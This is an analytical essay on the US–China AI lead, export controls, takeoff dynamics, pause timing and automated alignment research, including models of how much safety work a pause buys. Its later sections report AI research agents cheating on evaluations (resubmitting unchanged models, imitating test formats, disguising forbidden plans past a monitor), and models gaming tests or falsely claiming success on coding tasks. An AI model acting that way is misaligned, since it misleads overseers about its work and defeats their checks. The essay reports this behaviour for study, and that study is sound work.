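If computing power alone determined the lag, Chinese models would be much further behind. The earlier formula for a poorer developer that relies on falling costs gives a lag of 16 months for a sixteenfold disadvantage, if costs fall by a factor of four and budgets double each year. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress calculated a lag of about 13 months and thought distillation recovered about half of it. The measured lag is six or seven months, so Chinese developers make up at least about half of the lag that their shortage of chips would otherwise cause.

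Anthropic attributes the shortness of Chinese developers' lag mainly to chip smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation. If it is right, closing these routes would bring the lag closer to the 12 to 24 months in its first scenario. But Chinese developers also benefit from copying published methods, which export controls do not prevent.

National chip totals can also exaggerate the advantage of any one American developer, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and several developers share the rest. ChinaTalk noted that the 1.2 million H100-equivalents Chinese companies rent provide about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Several Chinese developers share that computing power, but it helps explain how they can train models close to those American companies released several months earlier.

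Any effect of a growing chip advantage would also take time to appear, because companies must install chips before they can train models on them. If the American advantage is larger in new chips than in those already installed, as the Institute for Progress projected for 2026, Chinese models could fall further behind in 2027. The lag between Chinese and American models has shown no clear trend so far.

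Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who name a shortage of computing power as a main constraint. One of them called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy the chips, so they have an interest in saying this. Their statements are still better evidence that the controls slow China down than the size of the model gap, which copying and distillation also affect.

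ChinaTalk tried to estimate how much the November rule would add to the lead. It measured how much later Chinese companies would reach a given total of computing power than they would have without the rule. By the end of 2028, each 10 percent of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay them by a little more than a month. The rule would therefore have to stop more than half of that rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

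A six-month delay in computing power would probably lengthen the lead in models by less than six months. If Chinese developers kept making up half of any shortage, the model lead would grow by three months, to nine or ten months. That is close to the nine months that Ahmed thought possible, but less than the year that Marsh's Plan B requires. Most of the increase would come after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a dangerous group of AI agents could appear.

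### What safety rules cost the lead

Scott Alexander compared the effects of chip sales and safety regulation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help cause mass casualties. Such testing might cost a company $25 million, compared with his guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6.

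That is about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity might raise it to 1 percent, and he added another 1 percent for future rules. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be 9.8 times as large. By the formula above, this shortens the American lead by three or four days.

Selling chips to China could shorten the US lead far more than safety laws would. Alexander cited a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued. Selling China more advanced chips would cut the ratio to about two. He found it inconsistent to oppose safety laws for the sake of the race while supporting these sales.

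The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's points but not his estimate of the cost of safety rules. It argues that the rules slow the whole organisation, because researchers must coordinate with evaluators and lawyers. As a comparison, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but the post argues that it burdens the business by far more than 2.5 percent. The post adds that lost speed would matter even more if AI begins to improve itself, and that rules tend to accumulate once regulators have the means to enforce them.

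The answer depends on how much safety rules slow a developer, which neither writer measured. If the rules made American developers 10 percent slower, the loss would be 1.2 months a year, almost a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. The loss would be trivial if the rules only added 1 or 2 percent to training costs. Both writers still thought restrictions on chip sales were probably worthwhile.

Their dispute is about fairly modest rules, not a pause. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want China to pause too, so his calculation does not show that the United States has a long enough lead to pause alone.

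### Ding's objections to Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, accused Anthropic of dogmatism. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he questioned seven assumptions in its paper:

| Anthropic's assumption | Ding's objection |
|---|---|
| Decisions in the next two years settle the competition | Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and people have been predicting AGI in two years since at least 2017 |
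| Armed forces can use new AI capabilities within weeks | Electricity took decades to transform them |
| With models of similar quality, China would adopt AI better | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate |
| The future holds either democratic or authoritarian leadership in AI | The two countries' AI industries are intertwined, and the American company Perplexity offers a Chinese model |
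| The Chinese government would have first access to a Chinese model like Mythos | This is partly valid, but the relevant Chinese rules are ambiguous |
| Chinese developers depend on large-scale distillation | Anthropic's broad language about distillation could harm American AI companies |
| A close race discourages responsible development | A large American lead does not necessarily make AI safer |

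The first objection matters most for export controls. Ding argued that controls could speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and move supply chains beyond US control. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, these drawbacks matter more and the early benefits matter less.

Alexander replied to a similar argument by saying that China would develop its own chips even if it could buy American ones. Beijing restricted H200 imports and kept promoting domestic chips after Washington had allowed the sales, which supports his view. Anthropic also pointed out that China began investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls. But Alexander expected China to become a serious competitor in computing power by about 2035 and probably to overtake the United States afterwards. A lead based on chips could therefore help a safety plan only if the dangerous period came before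 then.

One of Ding's readers objected that he had not taken seriously the possibility of very rapid improvement in AI. Ding did mention AI that improves itself, but expected organisations to adapt slowly even then. Slow adaptation is a good reason to doubt a sudden military or economic transformation, but an AI that escaped its developer's control could do damage before most organisations had adopted it. Ding's second and third objections therefore weaken Anthropic's case about competition with China more than the case for having time to work on alignment.

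On the last assumption, Ding cited Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, when teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at higher levels. This is indirect evidence at best, because the number of teams is not the same as the leader's margin over the next one.

Ding also warned that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if the two countries later wanted to use the chips to verify an agreement. But Anthropic expected talks to go best when the United States had a large lead. Marsh, writing for the AI Futures Project, had seen reasons why a longer lead could help or hinder an agreement.

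There is no agreement on how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, none had a clear answer.

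## How the gap changes during takeoff and when the leader stops

The lags that testers measured in 2026 predate takeoff, but plans that rely on a lead would use it during takeoff, when a developer's speed depends on its chips and on how much research its own AI can do. A six-month lag could then shrink to a few weeks or grow to more than a year, even if neither side changed its effort. The catch-up time, which limits how long the leader could stop, may also differ from the lag. One group of forecasters estimates a catch-up time of about a year and a lag of four to eight months.

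### Research speed during takeoff

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used a simple equation for how fast a developer improves its AI. In plain terms:

speed of progress = research ability of the current model × √(computing power spent on research)

Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer needs four times the computing power to double its speed. Gan assumed that computing power quadruples every year, in line with the growth in training runs since the early 2010s. That growth alone would double the speed of research each year. Better models speed it up further, and at the end of takeoff the developer's AI makes research ten times as fast as it did at the start, on the same chips.

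In this model, takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for an AI that fully automates software engineering. It ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, takeoff takes 18 months. The developer needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second.

Gan took the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project and described his numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The project's own forecasts are much less certain. Its median estimates for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but its 90th-percentile estimates for the length of takeoff range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

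### A follower six months behind

Suppose a follower reaches the Automated Coder six months after the leader and copies nothing. It then passes through the same capability levels, and at each level its models are as good at research as the leader's were. The lag therefore depends only on chips.

The following illustrative calculation uses Gan's assumptions. The speed that the leader's chips provide is defined as 1 at the start of takeoff and doubles every year, so after t months it is 2^(t ÷ 12). Because this growth is exponential, the research done between two dates is proportional to the rise in speed between them.

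1. The leader's speed rises from 1 to 2.83 in 18 months, so takeoff requires 1.83 units of research.
2. The follower starts in month 6, when the leader's chips provide a speed of 1.41.
3. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader at each date, it finishes when that speed has risen by another 1.83, to 3.24. This happens in month 20.4, so the lag at the end is 2.4 months.
4. If the follower has one eighth of the computing power, it works at √(1/8), or 0.35, of the leader's speed. The leader's speed must then rise by 1.83 ÷ 0.354 = 5.17, to 6.59, before the follower finishes. This happens in month 32.6, so the lag at the end is 14.6 months.

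The lag shrinks in the first case because the follower does the same work later, with more chips than the leader had at that stage. A follower with half the leader's computing power would have as much as the leader had six months earlier, so it would stay six months behind. It would gain on the leader if it had more than half, and fall further behind if it had less.

One company's lead over another is probably more like the first case, because the largest American companies have computing power of the same order. The US lead over China is more like the second, because the United States has 9 to 16 times as much computing power. A follower with one sixteenth of the leader's computing power finishes 19.5 months behind.

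Spending by individual companies gives a smaller ratio. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, compared the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. Microsoft's annual figure is about four and a half times Alibaba's, a ratio that would leave the follower about 11 months behind at the end.

Without copying, a company lead would probably shrink during takeoff and the national lead would grow. The shrinking company lead is a problem for Greenblatt's Plan C, which assumes the leading company has a lead of two to nine months. Against a rival with equal computing power, a two-month lead at the start of takeoff would shrink to about three weeks by the end, and a nine-month lead would shrink to less than four months.

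The length of takeoff changes the size of these effects but not their direction:

| Length of takeoff at full speed | Final lag, equal computing power | Final lag, one eighth of the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.8 months | 11.9 months |
| 18 months | 2.4 months | 14.6 months |
| 36 months | 0.9 months | 16.9 months |

All of these followers start six months behind. If computing power stopped growing, a follower with equal chips would stay six months behind, however long takeoff lasted. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether developers can keep quadrupling their computing power every year.

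The difference in capability can also grow while the lag shrinks. When the follower with equal computing power reaches the Automated Coder, the leader is a tenth of the way up Gan's capability scale. When the leader reaches the top in month 18, the follower is about halfway up. The lag falls from 6 months to 2.4 while the difference in capability grows nearly fivefold, because the leader advances so quickly in the last few months.

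The blogger thezvi made a similar observation about the present in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the Chinese model Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, but that "the months are denser now".

### Pausing while computing power keeps growing

A leader that pauses for six months at the start of takeoff, while continuing to add chips, is in the same position as the follower with equal computing power. It starts in month 6 and finishes in month 20.4, only 2.4 months later than it would have without the pause. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the finish by 5.2 months.

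Cutting back on capability research also lengthens takeoff less than one might expect. In another paper with the same model of takeoff, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated that if a company halves the share of its computing power it uses for capability research, from 50 percent to 25 percent, takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

A late pause delays the leader much more than an early one. If the leader stops for six months in month 15, halfway up the capability scale, it finishes about 5.2 months late. Little research remains by then, so the extra chips have less time to make up for the delay. Yet many safety researchers prefer late pauses.

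The calculation assumes that the leader keeps buying chips during the pause. If its investors lost interest or its suppliers sent the chips elsewhere, it could lose the full six months.

Even with an early pause, the leader reaches the capability levels just above the Automated Coder about six months late, the full length of the pause, and makes up time only afterwards. A rival could therefore pass it at an intermediate level, even if the leader still finished first.

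Suppose the rival is three months behind and has one eighth of the leader's computing power. It reaches the Automated Coder in month 3, while the leader is still paused there, and moves ahead. The leader resumes in month 6, passes the rival in the middle of month 7 and finishes almost a year before it. The rival is ahead for more than four months, but by less than 2 percent of the capability scale.

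A rival with as much computing power as the leader would be more likely to stay ahead after overtaking it. If the rival starts three months behind and the leader pauses for six, the rival moves ahead in month 3, stays ahead and finishes more than a month before the leader. A company that pauses alone among equally equipped competitors therefore risks losing the race, while the United States might only fall behind China briefly partway through.

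Gan treated a delay at any level of capability as a risk and set his deadline for every level, not only the last. How much a brief loss of the lead matters depends on what the rival could do in that time. If the intermediate level gave the rival a decisive ability to carry out cyberattacks, four months could be enough.

### Why catching up could take a year

These examples leave out copying, which would help a follower while the leader advances but not once the follower had caught up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

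The project did not show how it arrived at a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out what would have to be true for the estimate to hold. In his model, the follower moves forward in two ways:

follower's speed = speed of its own research + a fixed share of the remaining gap each month

The second term represents copying. When the gap is wide, the follower advances quickly because it has a lot to copy. As the gap narrows, it has less to copy, until it advances only through its own research.

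Suppose a leader is 100 units ahead and both sides advance at 16.7 units a month, so the follower lags by six months. The follower gains 13.3 units a month from copying and 3.3 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower closes the first 50 units in a little under four months. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, so by then the follower is advancing at 10 units a month, and the other 50 units take more than eight months. It catches up after about 12 months, twice the original lag.

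Gan's formula gives the share of the follower's progress that must come from copying at the moment the leader stops. If the catch-up time is 12 months, that share is 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for a six-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. He derived these shares from the AI Futures Project's estimate, so they are not evidence for it.

The leader has less time if a smaller share of the follower's progress comes from copying. Gan recalculated the catch-up time for several followers, all six months behind on the day the leader stops. The gap in the earlier example was slightly larger, because that follower reached the Automated Coder six months after the leader. He also gave the speed of each follower's own research relative to the leader's at the same level of capability. The square of this relative speed is the share of the leader's computing power that a follower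 would need to reach it.

| Share of follower's progress from copying | Computing power equivalent to its own research, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row would catch up in less than the six months it lags by, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

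The first row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, but it describes a very weak follower. The follower's own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. In Gan's scenario, a leader facing this follower could pause for three years, let the follower pass it, restart and still finish first, in month 39.6.

China has about 6 to 11 percent of America's computing power. If Chinese researchers used it as productively as Americans do, catching up would take about nine months, close to the time in the second row. It could take longer if Chinese developers are less productive, or if a larger share of their chips is unsuitable for training. It could take less time if American companies use more of their computing power to serve customers. A year is possible, but a planner who relied on it would be assuming that China's research is weaker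 than you would expect from its computing power.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the 100-unit example, the leader must keep at least a fifth of its original speed. At half speed, the gap would shrink towards 37.5 units and level off. If the leader later stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12.

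The catch-up time also falls while the leader waits, even if the gap does not change. In Gan's model, if both countries stopped at the start of takeoff but kept adding chips, a follower that resumed immediately would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. A catch-up time estimated today can therefore be too long to use for a later decision.

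### Whether a US slowdown would slow China

Like ChinaTalk, the AI Futures Project argued that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

The argument that followers depend on the leader's progress is strongest for distillation, which cannot take a follower past the model it copies. *America First*, a newsletter article by mtslive, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, coordination among American developers might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty, but it acknowledges that this is speculation.

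American companies could also slow the release of new capabilities more than their internal work, which would deprive distillers of new material while preserving the lead. But this would not slow takeoff inside the companies, so a plan that needs time for alignment would still require a pause there.

The AI Futures Project also argued that the American lead at superhuman levels might turn out larger if companies slowed down while they improved their security than if they raced. American companies are far from secure against state intelligence services, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The group recognised that slowing early would ordinarily reduce the lead, and its members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively at once. The argument works only if security improves during the slowdown, because a company that paused with poor security would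 leave its best model exposed for longer.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would slow down much if the US paused. Chinese developers do their own research, partly on smuggled and rented chips, and an American pause would not stop that research or the supply of chips.

Chinese developers can also keep copying without new American models by distilling the existing ones. A company that stops training but still sells access leaves its best public model available to them. In Gan's model, this is why the follower slows only gradually. If only some American companies pause, the follower can copy the others' models.

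The timing of the pause matters too. If American developers stopped just after building an Automated Coder, Chinese developers could reach the same level by copying, then use their own Automated Coder to go further. Their research would by then be much faster than it is today, so they would need copying less than at any earlier stage. Stopping well before the Automated Coder would slow Chinese developers more, but safety work would be less useful at that point.

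The Chinese government might also respond to an American pause by spending more, because it might see a chance to overtake. The follower in Gan's model cannot do this, because he fixed its research path in advance. The Chinese government could instead slow down too, and the AI Futures Project hoped that it might, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

Changes in the measured lag don't show whether China would keep catching up during an American pause. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three while the United States tightened export controls. Even if that low figure is correct, the narrowing could have come from research that would continue during a pause or from distillation of American models, which would fade.

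A law that stopped distillation of every American company's models would be a better test. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify, punish and deter foreign companies that distill American models.

mtslive proposed a more direct measure, the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. A developer could estimate it by training the same model with and without data from American ones. Outsiders cannot do this, because they do not have the training data. They could instead compare how quickly Chinese developers match American models that are on sale with how quickly they match models that American companies keep private. If the lags were similar, distillation would matter less than its advocates and critics suppose.

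A Chinese model that clearly beat the best public American model on broad private tests would be stronger evidence of independent progress, since distillation alone could not produce that result. Chinese progress while the American frontier stands still is less informative. When the top ECI score stalled for three months in 2025, no Chinese model was close to it, so Chinese developers still had plenty to copy. Continued progress would have been consistent with either independent development or distillation.

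The clearest evidence of how much a follower depends on copying might come only after a pause had begun. In the 100-unit example, a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from copying loses 40 percent of its speed in the first four months of the pause. A follower that relies on its own research keeps its speed and closes almost two thirds of the gap in that time, which would leave American developers about two months before it caught up.

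The AI Futures Project argued that the United States could always speed up again if China came close to dominance. To do so, officials would have to tell the two kinds of follower apart within those four months. A single Chinese release can change the measured lag by several months, so officials might need to test Chinese models more often, or get intelligence about models that Chinese developers had not yet released.

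## What the time could buy in safety

If American developers stopped, China would probably need about four months to a year to catch up. The benefit of that time depends on how much safety work researchers could finish in it, including alignment research, interpretability, testing and security. AI systems could do a growing share of all four.

### Which work AI can speed up

AI agents can write code and run experiments day and night, but they cannot shorten a test that has to run for a week or study a model that does not exist yet.

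| Work | What AI labour can speed up | What it can speed up much less |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Proposing training methods, writing code, running many small experiments | Long training runs, and confirming that a method works on the dangerous model |
| Interpretability | Searching a model's internal workings and describing what each part does | Confirming that the descriptions hold for the dangerous model |
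| Testing | Writing tests and reading the results | Watching a model work for days or weeks |
| Security | Finding and fixing flaws in software | Replacing hardware, vetting staff, arranging government help |
| Checking safety work done by AI | Repeating experiments and looking for errors in code | Human judgement about what the results mean |

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and the other 20 percent takes as long as before. The project then takes 28 percent of its old time, so a three-month pause allows almost 11 months of work at the old pace. If half the work cannot go faster, the same pause allows five and a half months of work, and more AI labour could not raise that above six months.

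A developer can do some of the slow work before it pauses, and security is the clearest case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that RAND found companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. Arranging that help takes time regardless of which model the company has, so a company gains by starting before the pause.

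Testing depends more on having the dangerous model. After its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe. It then added tests that directly targeted the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. The company learned what to look for from the incidents, so more months of the old tests might not have helped.

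### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

Developers have begun to hand alignment experiments to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains a model to remove a known safety failure with little human help. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules).

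In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addressed the more open problem of supervising models smarter than their supervisors. The researchers used a weak model to train a stronger one and measured how much of the performance gap between the two the training recovered. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days for about $18,000. Human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days.

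The most detailed study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. For each failure, the process was the same:

1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five other agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
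3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent uses the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
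6. The agents share their results and try again.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving on only one benchmark.

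For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20 percent. On the seven failures that the researchers covered, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

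The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck. The result is therefore better evidence that agents can search quickly than that they have better ideas. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so people may not need to set the direction on problems like these.

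Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what a leading company would do during a pause. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to fix all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

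That is quick progress, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent had optimised for the same audit that produced the final score. The researchers covered only the ten chosen failures and did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can change a model's behaviour again.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the test format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

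The 30-minute training runs made this pace possible. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Running more trials at once would take more chips and leave the agents fewer chances to learn from earlier results. The researchers worried that automated research could therefore improve alignment more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

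### Safety research that is hard to check

A leader also has to decide whether the work has made its next model safe, and no benchmark settles that. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could give a convincing but wrong answer even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

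They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is easy to verify, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus, but the dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Two of these matter most for a safety decision. One is inferring a powerful AI's aims from indirect evidence such as honesty tests, because researchers cannot safely let it act freely to see whether it does harm. The other is combining many results whose errors may be related.

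Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, there is a 5 percent chance that it is false, and they would all be wrong if it were, then the chance is at least 5 percent. More studies that rely on that assumption would not bring the chance below 5 percent.

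Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AIs doing research may make mistakes that no human would, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. People would also have far more research to read, and some arguments may be too hard for them to follow.

Current models already oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29 percent of samples. Research by Anthropic suggests that adding more agents may not help, because teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

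Other sciences correct errors through repeated attempts, but with a dangerous AI, the attempt that reveals the error could be the catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both of which need more research. AI could learn on easier tasks and carry its skill over to harder ones, or people could break hard judgements into parts they can check.

In the August study, by contrast, Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, partly because that made automation safer. Together, the two papers suggest that researchers could quickly fix known faults during a pause but might remain unsure about unknown ones.

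### How much safety research a ceiling on risk requires

None of these experiments measured how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan built a model around that unknown. In the model, which also contains the equation for research speed, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and

monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

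Safety knowledge protects against every later model, and each increase of 0.69 in that knowledge halves the danger. Slowing down reduces the second kind of danger per month but leaves more months in which the first kind can do harm. A slowdown therefore helps only if the extra time produces knowledge.

Gan then asked whether a regulator could both cap the monthly danger, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, and limit how long safety measures delay AI progress. His cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent together. His limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which is how long the rival would take to catch up.

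The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model of takeoff would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, which would bring a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To bring it under the ceiling, research must halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
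4. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the lead adds 12, which makes 30. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is 0.57, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed.

The assumed productivity, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, comes from two judgements by the AI Futures authors. They put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent in a full-speed takeoff, and at about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk while the United States stays ahead. Gan treated the second case as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculated that, to explain the difference, a month of research at the usual 5 percent of computing power must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

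With the same ceiling, a shorter lead requires more productive research:

| Lead, as catch-up time | Time available | Productivity below which no policy works | Productivity at which one known policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.96 | 1.47 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The third column gives only necessary conditions, because it assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the whole period, leaving none for building the next model. The last column is for a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, in which the developer uses all its computing power for safety research during the lead, then follows its original development path. After 12 months, its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Gan calculated the last row, and his formulas give the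 other two.

If research is as productive as Gan assumed, learn-then-replay needs a lead of about four and a half months. With a year's lead and the lowest research productivity at which the policy still works, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers would receive nothing until takeoff ended in month 30, so they would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

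These figures follow from the AI Futures authors' judgements, so they are not evidence that the judgements are right. Gan also set the ceiling so that, at the assumed productivity, a developer that slowed down just enough to obey it would use exactly a year of lead. The finding that a year is roughly enough is therefore partly a result of that choice. Gan cites much lower forecasts of catastrophe, one of 25 percent by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion.

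The model also assumes that extra computing power speeds up safety research only modestly, so that 20 times as much makes research 2.74 times as fast. If automated researchers could raise that speedup to five times, the minimum would fall from 17.2 months to 9.4, which fits within takeoff even without a lead. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a speedup like this for measurable failures, but the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues would reduce it.

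A pause helps much less if the developer's computing power doesn't go to safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points. If customers get all the computing power instead, the best-timed pause cuts it by only 12 points. Moving computing power from customers to safety research without a delay cuts it by 29 points. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development by limiting its computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

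### Spending the time early or late

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plans usually put the pause late, when AI helpers are more useful. An early pause protects more of takeoff, but some of what researchers learn may not apply to later models. Gan compared the two for a 12-month pause, varying how much stronger models help safety research and how much knowledge survives until the end of takeoff:

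| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Risk after an immediate pause | Risk after a pause at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, pausing immediately leaves the risk only 3 percentage points higher than pausing on the best date. Waiting too long is worse. In the first case, a short pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the risk, because the model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to protect.

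A limit on monthly danger also affects when to pause, because a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach. With the assumptions in the last row and a limit three times as high as Gan's, a 12-month pause keeps danger under the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models. With Gan's limit, no start date keeps danger low enough.

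The comparison probably favours early pauses too much. In Gan's scenario, better models speed up capability research tenfold but safety research at most threefold. People who want to pause late often expect AI helpers to transform safety research too, and a late pause would look better if safety research also became ten times as productive. But if harder failures take days to observe, as Chen and colleagues expect, even a threefold gain might be optimistic.

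A leader can divide its time among several short pauses. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development. Pausing at each stage would let researchers check whether the old methods still worked. But a company that pauses often early on may have no time left when its AI is most useful for research.

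### Whether a few months are enough

If very small risks would require many years of work, as Lifland thinks, then safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed. At half the assumed productivity, meeting the ceiling would take at least 34 months of research, which requires a lead of at least 16 months. At a quarter, it would take 69 months of research and a lead of more than four years. No measured national lead is close to that long, and neither is the one to three years in Greenblatt's Plan B.

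Developers may also have only weeks to decide whether they can trust the AIs doing their research. If developers cannot check the AIs' most important conclusions, a longer pause may only give them more work they cannot evaluate.

A few months could still matter a great deal, because risk can fall substantially without falling below a strict ceiling. Gan's formula for a pause gives the chance of catastrophe when the leader pauses at the start of takeoff, moves its capability computing power to safety research, and then resumes its original path:

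| Length of pause | Research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| 3 months | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 65% |
| 12 months | 15% | 38% | 56% |

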